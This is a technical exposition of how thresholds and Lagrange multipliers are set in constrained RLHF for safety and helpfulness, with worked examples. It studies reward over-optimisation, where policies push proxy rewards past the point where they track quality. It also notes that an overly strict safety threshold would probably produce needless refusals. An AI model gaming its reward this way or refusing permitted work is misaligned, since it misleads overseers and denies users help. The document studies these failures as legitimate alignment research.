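The most direct choice of threshold is the boundary that annotators have already drawn between safe and unsafe responses. Dai and colleagues' cost model places this boundary at zero, and their first round of training required an average cost of at most zero. This requirement is weak because a policy can meet it by giving clearly harmful responses half the time and clearly safe ones the other half. Their starting model's responses were already split almost evenly across the boundary.

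Safe RLHF lowered its limit on average cost to −3 in the second and third rounds. A single response with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance of being labelled harmful, but an average of −3 does not imply that 5% of responses are harmful. A policy that scores 5 on a fifth of its responses and −5 on the rest also averages −3, and about 20% of its responses are harmful. In practice, annotators judged 2.45% of the final model's responses harmful, down from 53.08% for the starting model. Each round also brought new prompts, labels and reward models, so the improvement can't be attributed to the stricter limit alone.

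A developer who measures violations with a yes/no indicator can instead set the limit at the rate they are willing to tolerate. This rate needs a correction for the classifier's errors. The classifier that Pandit and colleagues trained on labels alone wrongly flagged 4.7% of safe responses and missed 1.5% of unsafe ones. If 1% of a policy's responses were really unsafe, it would flag

$$0.01\times 0.985+0.99\times 0.047\approx 5.6\%$$

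of them. A developer who tolerates 1% should therefore set the limit at about 5.6%. This correction assumes that the error rates stay the same during training. A policy that learns to avoid false alarms could use up the whole allowance on real violations.

Training can hit a required rate quite accurately in simple cases. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, reports a test in which a linear classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. With an adjustable multiplier, the classifier hit the target for 15 of 20 step sizes. When the researchers used the same 20 values as fixed penalty weights, only one avoided a collapse towards 50% or 100%, and it overshot to 75%. The test did not involve a language model, and the probability came from the classifier itself, so there was no measurement error to correct.

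*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) lets the developer set the acceptable probability that training returns a model that breaks the limit. This is different from a tolerated violation rate. To keep the probability of failure low, the method trains against a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost constraint. The training threshold is therefore stricter than the one the developer cares about, and this stricter threshold has to be attainable.

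A further option is to ask for a share of the improvement that is available. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami compare the reference policy with a *greedy policy*, which always picks the response with the highest estimated score on the enforced objective. They set the threshold 70% of the way from one to the other:

$$b=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\hat R\big]+0.7\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{greedy}}\big[\hat R\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\hat R\big]\Big)$$

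Here $\hat R$ is the estimated reward, which measures helpfulness in their experiment. With the reference policy at −0.887, their threshold of −0.647 puts the greedy policy at about −0.545.

Any share below 100% is attainable under the estimated reward if the greedy policy scores higher than the reference policy. A share, like a margin over the reference policy, can be used even though the reward has no fixed zero point, but it measures only relative improvement. Latham and Moharrami note that their threshold is not an externally calibrated minimum of welfare.

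The greedy policy was easy to compute because it chose between two recorded responses to each prompt. A language model can write vastly more than two, and a search for the highest-scoring one would tend to find text that the reward model scores too highly. A developer would have to estimate the upper end of the attainable range another way, such as by sampling 50 responses per prompt and keeping the best.

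A threshold set as a share can also be too low to have any effect, because training on the optimised objective alone may raise the enforced score above it. In tests on synthetic data, Latham and Moharrami avoided this by placing the threshold between the average score of the best policy with a multiplier of 0 and that of the best policy with a multiplier of 5. This ensured that the threshold was attainable but strict enough to affect the result.

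### The point where a reward stops tracking quality

None of these methods accounts for whether a higher score still means a better response. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues based their thresholds on this question. They trained GPT-2, a small model even then, on DailyDialog, a collection of transcribed conversations between people. The model had to write the next utterance given the conversation so far.

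Two rewards compared the model's utterance with the one in the transcript. METEOR, a standard measure from machine translation, scored the overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent reward was 1 if a classifier assigned both utterances the same purpose, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise. The researchers used a separate evaluation score between 0 and 1 as their measure of an utterance's true quality. It averaged three measures of word overlap and three of length and variety.

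They first trained models on each of the two rewards separately, without a KL penalty. In both cases, the evaluation score rose with the reward at first, then fell as the reward kept rising. They called the turning point the *proxy point*, because beyond it the reward is no longer a good proxy for quality.

The turning point for one reward depended on the level of the other. To find the best combination, the researchers fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from these runs and took its highest point, ignoring regions with little data. The resulting thresholds, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, worked better in later training than the proxy points they had found for each reward separately.

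They then compared several ways of training with these numbers:

| Method | What training maximises | Role of the proxy points |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Fixed weighted sum of the rewards, with a limit on divergence from the reference policy | None |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of the rewards to the proxy points, with fixed weights | Targets |
| µ-PPO | Closeness to the reference policy | Minimums |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the reference policy | Exact targets |
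| All-PPO | Fixed weighted sum of the rewards | Maximums |

µ-PPO and ξ-PPO make closeness to the reference policy the objective, though it is normally a side condition, and treat both rewards as constraints. The aim is for the policy to diverge from the reference only as much as it needs to bring the rewards to the level where they are most informative. Without the constraints, the best policy would be the reference policy itself.

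These two methods reached higher evaluation scores than ordinary PPO and the other variants, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The comparison was fair in tuning effort, since PPO and PPO-SAT each got ten preliminary runs to find good weights, the same number that the researchers used to find the proxy points. They show the gain only as training curves averaged over five runs and don't state its size, but the plot's axis runs from 0.58 to 0.70, so the gain cannot be much more than 0.1. When they trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, ξ-PPO was also more stable.

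Raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% made ξ-PPO perform worse. With lower thresholds (about 0.21 for METEOR and 0.43 for intent), the policy soon met them, and training could then focus on keeping it close to the reference policy. The evaluation score therefore rose faster at first, but it levelled off at a lower value. With higher thresholds (about 0.25 and 0.53), training put too little weight on keeping the policy close to the reference policy and pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful.

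Ten preliminary runs take a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried to find the thresholds within a single run. They used the Nelder–Mead method, a gradient-free search that needs only the evaluation score at each point. With two rewards, the search keeps three pairs of thresholds. The researchers train the policy until it reaches a pair and evaluate it there. The search then replaces the worst-scoring pair with a new one on the other side of the better two.

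This single run performed strongly even though it took only 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one. It did not always find the best thresholds, and one plotted search stopped at a local maximum.

When the researchers started the search from random pairs of thresholds, it proposed combinations the policy could not reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. They therefore started it close to the untrained policy's own scores. They also gave the policy at most an eighth of the run to reach each pair, because it would otherwise have spent most of its training on unattainable ones. They acknowledge that some of the starting pairs may already have been reasonable, because only a small range of pairs was attainable, and this would make the search look better than it might with more rewards.

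The larger weakness is the evaluation score. No person judged the responses, and the researchers chose the six measures to produce over-optimisation, not to model human preferences. The study therefore shows that constraints can hold two rewards near a chosen point and that this helps when the point is right, but not where the turning points lie for reward models trained on human comparisons. To find those, all of these methods require a trusted measure of quality, such as regular human ratings during training.

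A threshold on an enforced objective can be too high even if the policy can reach it. If a safety reward stops tracking safety above 3, for example, a threshold of 4 is harmful because it forces the policy to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

### A minimum or a target

A score can keep rising after it passes its minimum. Once the policy comfortably exceeds the threshold, the multiplier falls towards zero and training stops rewarding that score, but other parts of the objective can still raise it. This happened with µ-PPO, whose intent score kept rising past its proxy point. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that this may explain why µ-PPO performed slightly worse than ξ-PPO.

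An exact target keeps the score near the target because its multiplier can become negative. Training then penalises the policy for scoring above the target, and it rewards increases when the score is below. In the experiments, ξ-PPO came close to both targets.

All-PPO, which sets a maximum for each reward but no minimum, did less well. It kept both rewards below their proxy points, but its multipliers and scores swung widely during training. The researchers attribute its weaker result to this instability. The method's objective pushes up the same rewards that its constraints hold down.

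The better form depends on why the developer set the threshold. A target suits a reward that becomes misleading at high levels. It is generally a poor choice for safety, because it would penalise a policy for becoming safer even if the policy stayed just as helpful. A minimum suits safety, provided that training for helpfulness keeps the policy from refusing everything. If the safety reward is unreliable above some level, the developer can combine a minimum with a higher maximum and allow any level between them.

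### Strict feasibility

For the usual theory of multipliers to apply, it is not enough that some policy meets the thresholds. Li and colleagues assume *strict feasibility*, also called Slater's condition, which requires a single policy $\bar\pi$ that beats every threshold by some margin $\xi>0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\bar\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[R_j(x,y)\big]\;\ge\;b_j+\xi\quad\text{for every } j\in\mathcal{H}$$

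The opening example shows why the margin matters. One policy meets its threshold of 1, but none exceeds it, and no finite multiplier produces that policy.

A single policy must meet all the thresholds at once. Suppose one response scores 1 on privacy and 0 on accuracy, and the only alternative scores 0 and 1. However often the policy chooses each response, its average scores on the two objectives add up to 1, so a developer can require 0.6 on either objective but not on both. Minimums of 0.5 on both are attainable with no margin, and minimums of 0.4 leave a margin of 0.1 on each.

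When thresholds are unattainable, the multipliers grow without bound. With minimums of 0.6 on both objectives, the two shortfalls add up to 0.2 whatever the policy does. If each update raises a multiplier in proportion to its shortfall, the sum of the multipliers grows by at least 0.2 times the step size at every update.

If the developer in the opening example sets a single threshold of 1.1 on safety, the multiplier keeps rising until the unsafe response's 2-point lead in helpfulness no longer matters, and the policy gives the safe response almost every time. Setting the safety threshold slightly too high therefore produces a policy that pursues only safety, which on a real model probably means needless refusals.

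Capping the multipliers stops them from growing without limit, but the constrained rewards can still outweigh the main objective. Moskovitz and colleagues capped the weight on each constrained reward at 1 and gave the main objective, closeness to the reference policy, the remainder of a total weight of 2. If both rewards stay below their thresholds for long enough, their weights approach 1 and the main objective's weight approaches zero. This matches what they saw when they set the thresholds 10% too high.

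Thresholds that are attainable by only a small margin also cause trouble. Let $J_{\max}$ be the best value of the objective without any threshold, and let $\tilde\pi$ be a policy that beats a single threshold by $\rho$ and achieves an objective of $J(\tilde\pi)$. Latham and Moharrami show that the optimal multiplier satisfies

$$\lambda^*\;\le\;\frac{J_{\max}-J(\tilde\pi)}{\rho}$$

At the optimal multiplier, no policy's objective plus $\lambda^*$ times its margin can exceed the best value attainable under the threshold, which is at most $J_{\max}$. So $J(\tilde\pi)+\lambda^*\rho\le J_{\max}$, and rearranging gives the bound.

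In the opening example, if $\tilde\pi$ always gives the safe response, the bound on the multiplier is about 21 for a threshold of 0.90 and 213 for one of 0.99. The actual multipliers are 4.2 and 6.6, so the bound is very loose, but an algorithm that uses it to set its search range has to search a range ten times as wide for the higher threshold.

### Testing the thresholds before training

With a single enforced objective, the greedy policy provides a simple test. No policy can have a higher average under the estimated reward, so if the greedy policy falls short of the threshold, every other policy does too. Latham and Moharrami turn this into a certificate that allows for errors in the reward model:

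$$\rho_{\text{cert}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{greedy}}\big[\hat R\big]-b-e$$

The allowance $e$ is an upper bound on the error in the greedy policy's estimated average, at a chosen confidence level. It shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, provided they cover the relevant kinds of response. If $\rho_{\text{cert}}$ is positive, the threshold is strictly feasible with a margin of at least $\rho_{\text{cert}}$. If it is negative, the threshold may still be attainable, but the data are insufficient to prove it.

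The certificate can be hard to obtain in practice. In the experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF, the greedy policy exceeded the threshold by about 0.10, so the allowance $e$ would have to be smaller than that. Under the basic formula, $e$ grows exponentially with the size of the reward model's fitted parameters. That size was about 116 in the experiment, which puts $e$ many orders of magnitude above 0.10. The paper also derives a refined formula, but it does not claim that the experiment establishes feasibility under the true rewards.

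For a full language model, the nearest practical test is to train a policy on the enforced objective alone and have people check a sample of its responses. If the policy's average score is comfortably above the threshold and the responses are as good as their scores indicate, the threshold is attainable. If the average falls short, a policy trained on helpfulness as well is unlikely to score higher on the enforced objective.

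A developer has to test multiple thresholds together, because the greedy policy for one objective may do badly on another. If a policy meets every threshold, a weighted average of its scores must be at least the same weighted average of the thresholds. The thresholds therefore conflict if no policy can reach that average. In the privacy and accuracy example, every policy averages 0.5 under equal weights, so none can score at least 0.6 on both. To prove that thresholds are compatible, the developer has to find one policy that exceeds them all.

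Some conflicts come from the situation, and training can't remove them. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study an AI that advises an attacker and a defender with directly opposed interests. The AI can't tell them apart, so it gives both the same advice, and the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender. They prove that if the advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, the attacker can always work out his. If one constraint requires that defenders can always find their best strategy and another requires that attackers sometimes can't, no policy in this setting can satisfy both.

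The theorem covers only the extreme case of full help, and a threshold usually requires less. Mattsson and colleagues also construct a game in which revealing part of the information raises the defender's expected payoff from 1/2 to 3/4, but revealing all of it leaves the payoff at 1/2. So helping the defender doesn't always help the attacker, even when both see the same advice, and the theorem gives no reason to think that moderate thresholds on helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

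### Thresholds that can give way

A developer who cannot establish that a threshold $b$ is feasible can let training relax it. The requirement becomes an average of at least $b-u$, where training chooses the slack $u\ge 0$ and incurs a penalty of $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}u^2$. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) uses this kind of relaxation, called *resilient*, in supervised fine-tuning with a separate constraint on each training example. Enough slack makes any set of constraints attainable, so the method does not need an assumption like strict feasibility.

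The penalty also keeps the multiplier finite. Training increases the slack $u$ until the marginal penalty, $\alpha u$, equals the multiplier $\lambda$, so the policy ends up missing the threshold by $\lambda/\alpha$. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) compares the effect to weight decay, a standard technique that continually shrinks a model's parameters, but here it is the multipliers that shrink.

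With $\alpha=50$, the impossible threshold of 1.1 in the opening example leads to a multiplier of about 5.9 and an average safety score of 0.98. But slack also weakens thresholds the policy could have met. With the same $\alpha$, a threshold of 0.90 produces an average of only 0.83. A larger $\alpha$ brings the average closer to 0.90, but also lets the multiplier grow more when the threshold is impossible to meet.

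## Folding the thresholds into shifted rewards

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number, so they cannot directly enforce separate minimums on other rewards. The usual approach is to subtract each threshold from its reward, multiply the result by an adjustable weight, and add it to the main objective. For any fixed weights, this is an ordinary RLHF problem whose solution has an explicit formula.

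### Subtracting the threshold

The *shifted reward* for an enforced objective $j$ is the reward minus its threshold:

$$\tilde R_j(x,y)=R_j(x,y)-b_j$$

Since $b_j$ is the same for every prompt and response, it comes out of the average unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[\tilde R_j(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[R_j(x,y)\big]-b_j$$

The left-hand side is at least zero exactly when the average reward is at least $b_j$. Suppose three responses score 4, 1 and −2 on safety and the threshold is 0.5. Their average is 1, which exceeds the threshold by 0.5. The shifted scores are 3.5, 0.5 and −2.5, which average 0.5.

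The same substitution appears in earlier work on constrained Markov decision processes. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study processes with many steps, each counting $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. A constant $c$ at every step adds up to $c/(1-\gamma)$, so they subtract $(1-\gamma)b$ at each step to take $b$ off the total. With $\gamma=0.9$, that is a tenth of the threshold per step. A response in RLHF is a single step, which corresponds to $\gamma=0$, so the whole threshold is subtracted at once.

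### Costs, budgets and margins

Papers that use a cost model, or a margin over the reference policy, fit the same form once the signs are right. If the reward is the cost with its sign reversed, the translations are as follows:

| Paper | Requirement | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Average of $R$ is at least $b$ | $R-b$ |
| Dai and colleagues | Average of $C$, plus $d$, is at most 0 | $-C-d$ |
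| Pandit and colleagues | Average of $C$, minus $d$, is at most 0 | $d-C$ |
| *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* | Average of $C$ is at most $\tau$ | $\tau-C$ |
| Huang and colleagues | Average of $R$ beats the reference policy's by $m$ | $R-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R]-m$ |

In the second row, if the average of $C+d$ is at most zero, the average of $-C$ is at least $d$, so the threshold $b$ is $d$. The later limit of −3 on average cost corresponds to $d=3$. With that limit, a response with a cost of −5 has a shifted reward of 2. A response with a cost of −1 has a shifted reward of −2, even though the cost model gives it only a 27% chance of being harmful.

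The second and third rows use opposite sign conventions for $d$. Setting $d = 0.1$ requires an average cost of −0.1 or less in one paper but allows an average cost of up to 0.1 in the other, so a developer who copies a value between the two has to reverse its sign.

### The Lagrangian

Let $J(\pi)$ be the main objective, the weighted sum of the optimised rewards minus the KL penalty. The *Lagrangian* adds each average shifted reward, multiplied by its multiplier $\lambda_j\ge 0$:

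$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)+\sum_{j\in\mathcal{H}}\lambda_j\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[R_j(x,y)-b_j\big]$$

A policy that falls 0.2 short on an objective with a multiplier of 3 therefore loses 0.6 points. All the rewards in this expression are averages over the same prompts and responses, so they merge into one combined reward,

$$S_\lambda(x,y)=\sum_{k\in\mathcal{S}}w_kR_k(x,y)+\sum_{j\in\mathcal{H}}\lambda_j\big(R_j(x,y)-b_j\big)$$

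and the Lagrangian becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[S_\lambda(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

This is the ordinary RLHF goal with $S_\lambda$ as the reward.

There is an apparent conflict with the original problem, in which a policy gets no credit for exceeding a threshold. In the Lagrangian, a surplus of 0.2 with a multiplier of 3 adds 0.6 points. The resolution is that the multipliers are not free weights. For each policy, take the multipliers that make $\mathcal{L}$ as *small* as possible. If the policy meets every threshold, the smallest value is $J(\pi)$, with all the multipliers at zero, and the credit disappears. If it misses a threshold, $\mathcal{L}$ falls without limit as that multiplier grows. Maximising this smallest value over policies therefore selects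 the best policy among those that meet the thresholds, which is the original problem:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$$

In practice it is easier to reverse the order, finding the best policy for given multipliers and then searching over the multipliers. This is the *dual problem*:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\max_\pi\;\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$$

If the thresholds are strictly feasible, swapping the order of the maximum and minimum does not change the answer, because $\mathcal{L}$ is concave in the policy (its graph never curves upwards) and linear in the multipliers.

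The search over multipliers needs to know which way to move each one. With the policy fixed, the derivative is just the average shifted reward:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\lambda_j}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[R_j(x,y)-b_j\big]$$

Since the search minimises over $\lambda$, each multiplier moves against its derivative. It rises when the average is below the threshold and falls when the average is above it, but never goes below zero. Li and colleagues point out that the main algorithms differ in how they estimate this average and how fully they re-optimise the policy between updates.

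### The best policy for fixed multipliers

For fixed multipliers, the best policy has a closed form that was known well before constrained RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it for any reward, so the result applies to $S_\lambda$. The paper introduced DPO, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Each prompt can be treated separately, because the policy may choose its probabilities for one prompt independently of the others. For a prompt $x$, the quantity to maximise is

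$$\sum_y\pi(y|x)\Big[S_\lambda(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]$$

Taking out a factor of $-\beta$ and moving $S_\lambda$ inside the logarithm gives

$$-\beta\sum_y\pi(y|x)\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\big(S_\lambda(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, the *normaliser*, turns them into probabilities:

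$$\pi_\lambda(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\big(S_\lambda(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z_\lambda(x)},\qquad Z_\lambda(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\big(S_\lambda(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The quantity to maximise is then

$$\beta\ln Z_\lambda(x)-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_\lambda(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it equals zero only when $\pi=\pi_\lambda$. So $\pi_\lambda$ is the unique best policy.

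The formula reweights the reference policy. For two responses $y$ and $y'$, the normaliser cancels and

$$\frac{\pi_\lambda(y|x)}{\pi_\lambda(y'|x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)}\exp\Big(\frac{S_\lambda(x,y)-S_\lambda(x,y')}{\beta}\Big)$$

A lead of 0.1 in combined reward raises the odds of a response by about 11% when $\beta$ is 1 and multiplies them by 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.05.

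A developer cannot usually apply the formula directly to a language model, because $Z_\lambda(x)$ sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating this sum takes a lot of computation. Training aims for the policy $\pi_\lambda$, but a neural network may not be able to represent it exactly.

### A two-response example

Li and colleagues test their training method on a very small problem that also shows how a multiplier produces the required average. The problem has one prompt and two responses, $y_0$ and $y_1$. The optimised reward is 1 for $y_0$ and 0 for $y_1$. The shifted safety reward is −0.7 for $y_0$ and 0.3 for $y_1$, equivalent to safety scores of 0 and 1 with a threshold of 0.7. The average safety score is the probability of $y_1$, so the policy must give $y_1$ at least 70% of the time. The reference policy already gives it exactly 70% of the time,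 and $\beta$ is 0.05.

The combined rewards are

$$S_\lambda(y_0)=1-0.7\lambda,\qquad S_\lambda(y_1)=0.3\lambda$$

and they differ by $1-\lambda$. The formula for the odds gives

$$\frac{\pi_\lambda(y_0)}{\pi_\lambda(y_1)}=\frac{0.3}{0.7}\,e^{20(1-\lambda)}$$

| $\lambda$ | $S_\lambda(y_0)$ | $S_\lambda(y_1)$ | Probability of $y_0$ | Average shifted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | almost 1 | −0.70 |
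| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.76 | −0.46 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.055 | 0.245 |

With $\lambda=0$ safety has no weight, and the policy almost always gives $y_0$. At $\lambda=0.9$ the safety term nearly cancels the helpfulness lead of $y_0$, but $y_0$ still has a slightly higher combined reward. Because $\beta$ is so small, that makes $y_0$ the more likely response. At $\lambda=1.1$ the policy is safer than the threshold requires and less helpful than it could be. Only $\lambda=1$ brings the average shifted reward to zero, so $\lambda^*=1$. The combined rewards are then equal, so the best policy is the reference policy.

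The probabilities change quickly near the right multiplier. For a single enforced objective, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* and *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* both derive the rate of change, which in the present notation is

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\lambda(\cdot|x)}\big[R_j(x,y)\big]=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda(\cdot|x)}\big(R_j(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

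Variance is never negative, so raising the multiplier never lowers the average score on the enforced objective. In the example, the variance at $\lambda=1$ is $0.3\times0.7=0.21$ and the rate is 4.2. An error of 0.01 in the multiplier therefore changes the share of safe responses by about 4 percentage points. With $\beta=1$, the change would be about 0.2 points.

A smaller $\beta$ makes the response to $\lambda$ even steeper, and with no KL penalty the method fails. The best policy would always give $y_0$ for any $\lambda$ below 1 and $y_1$ for any $\lambda$ above 1. At $\lambda = 1$, every policy would score the same, so maximising the combined reward would not single out the mixture that the threshold requires. Ding and colleagues warn of this problem in constrained Markov decision processes generally, where fixing even the optimal multiplier does not turn the task into an ordinary one.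 Assuming that it does is called the *scalarization fallacy*. The KL penalty avoids the problem here by making the best policy unique for each $\lambda$.

### Where the threshold enters

In the example, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers both combined rewards by $0.2\lambda$, to $1-0.9\lambda$ and $0.1\lambda$. Their difference is still $1-\lambda$, so the odds stay the same. At $\lambda=1$ the policy gives $y_1$ 70% of the time whether the threshold is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

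This holds generally. With one enforced objective, and $R_s$ for the weighted sum of the optimised rewards, the numerator of the best policy is

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\Big(\frac{R_s(x,y)+\lambda R_j(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\exp\Big(\!-\frac{\lambda b}{\beta}\Big)$$

The last factor is the same for every response, so it cancels with the same factor in the normaliser. For a fixed multiplier, the threshold therefore does not affect how likely the policy is to produce each response.

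It does affect which multiplier is right. At $\lambda=1$, a threshold of 0.9 leaves an average shifted reward of −0.2, so the multiplier has to rise. A threshold of 0.5 leaves a surplus of 0.2, so the multiplier has to fall. Solving the odds formula for the multiplier at which the policy meets the threshold exactly gives

$$\lambda^*=1+0.05\,\ln\Big(\frac{0.3}{0.7}\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}\Big)$$

which is about 0.958 for $b=0.5$, exactly 1 for $b=0.7$, and about 1.067 for $b=0.9$.

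The *dual function*, which is the value of the Lagrangian under the best policy for each $\lambda$, shows the same separation. From the derivation above, it is the average of $\beta\ln Z_\lambda(x)$. Taking the constant factor out of the normaliser gives

$$g(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ln\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\Big(\frac{R_s(x,y)+\lambda R_j(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big]-\lambda b$$

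Latham and Moharrami use this form in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, with the threshold only in the last term. Huang and colleagues keep the shifted reward inside the exponential. The two expressions are equal, and their slope is the best policy's average reward minus the threshold.

A developer can therefore leave the threshold out of the reward signal and use it only when updating the multiplier. Dai and colleagues did this by using the plain cost $C$ as the training signal at the end of each response and the constant $d$ only in the update of $\lambda$. For the same reason, tightening the threshold after freezing the multiplier does not change the best policy.

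The cancellation relies on the Lagrangian simply subtracting the threshold. Pandit and colleagues instead penalise only the positive part of the average violation, $\max\{\mathbb{E}[C]-d,\,0\}$, with a fixed weight. This penalty applies only when the average cost exceeds the threshold, so changing the threshold can change the policy even if the weight stays the same.

### Different thresholds for different prompts

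A developer can't set a higher safety minimum on medical questions than on gardening questions by subtracting a threshold $b(x)$ that depends on the prompt. The constraint applies to the overall average, so only the mean of $b(x)$ affects it, as with the arbitrary offset $f(x)$ in a reward model's scores. The individual thresholds also don't affect the best policy at a fixed multiplier, because $\lambda b(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt and cancels in $Z_\lambda(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues prove the general result that adding any function of the prompt alone to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

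The outcome can be the reverse of what the developer intended. Suppose half of the prompts are like the one in the example, and on the other half the unsafe response leads by 2 points in helpfulness instead of 1. The developer asks for at least 10% safe responses on the first kind and at least 90% on the second, where helpfulness favours the unsafe response more strongly. The mean threshold is 50%, and the multiplier that meets it is about 1.46, well above the 1-point lead and well below the 2-point lead. The best policy therefore gives the safe response more than 99.99% of the time on the first kind of prompt and less than 0.01% of the time on the second.

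If the developer can sort prompts into a few categories, giving each category its own constraint and multiplier solves this. In the example, the multipliers are about 0.85 for the first kind of prompt and 2.07 for the second, and the policy gives exactly 10% safe responses on the first and 90% on the second. Each minimum still applies to the average within a category, so a category that mixes easy and hard prompts can have the same problem on a smaller scale.

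Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this offsetting "safety compensation". To prevent it, they replace each cost with its positive part, $\max\{C(x,y),0\}$, before averaging. A safe response then counts as zero however low its cost, so it cannot make up for an unsafe one. In terms of rewards, this means keeping only the negative part of the shifted reward, $\min\{R_j(x,y)-b(x),0\}$. The threshold no longer cancels, because it determines which responses receive a penalty.

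In each training batch, their algorithm rewards safe responses (those with a cost of zero or less) for helpfulness alone, and the others for helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times the cost. In one experiment, they started from a model whose average cost already met the limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the usual average constraint made it no safer, while training with the rectified cost reduced the number of unsafe responses. The cost model that guided the training also determined which responses counted as unsafe, so this result shows that the penalty reduced violations hidden by the average, but not how people would judge the responses.

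The stricter requirement is harder to satisfy exactly. The average of a non-negative quantity can't be below zero, so no policy can get strictly below a limit of zero, and strict feasibility fails. The formula for the best policy also gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce, so raising the multiplier makes unsafe responses rarer but never eliminates them.

### Zero multipliers and the price of a threshold

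At the solution of the constrained problem with an average threshold, each multiplier and its average shifted reward satisfy

$$\lambda_j^*\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi^*(\cdot|x)}\big[R_j(x,y)-b_j\big]=0$$

This condition is *complementary slackness*. If the best policy exceeds a threshold, the average shifted reward is positive, so lowering the multiplier lowers the Lagrangian, and the minimum over $\lambda_j\ge0$ is at $\lambda_j=0$. If the multiplier is positive, the policy meets its threshold exactly. In both cases, the multiplier times the average shifted reward is zero, so a surplus adds nothing to the Lagrangian.

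Whether a threshold changes the policy depends partly on $\beta$. In Li and colleagues' example, with $\beta=0.05$ and no threshold, the policy gives the safe response about five times in a billion, so practically any positive threshold changes the policy. With $\beta=1$, the KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference, and the policy gives the safe response 46% of the time without any threshold. The multiplier is therefore zero for any threshold below 0.46.

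With a single enforced objective, the developer can first check whether the best policy on the optimised objective alone already meets the threshold. If it does, the multiplier is zero and that policy is the solution. Latham and Moharrami's algorithm begins with this check. With several enforced objectives, a policy trained without constraints may meet one threshold but miss another, and raising the multiplier for the objective that falls short can push the other below its minimum. The developer then has to find the multipliers together.

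The dual function $g(\lambda)$ shows why a multiplier equals the rate at which raising its threshold lowers the best achievable value of the main objective. Under a threshold $b$, that value is the minimum of $g(\lambda)$, in which the threshold appears only as $-\lambda b$. Raising $b$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ lowers $g$ at the old multiplier $\lambda^*$ by $\lambda^*\varepsilon$. The best multiplier also moves slightly, but $g$ is flat at its minimum, so this changes the value by a much smaller amount. *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, a chapter of lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London, derives the same result for constrained problems in general and uses the economic term *shadow prices* for the multipliers. In its example of a firm that makes several goods, the multiplier on a scarce input is the extra profit that one more unit of it would bring.

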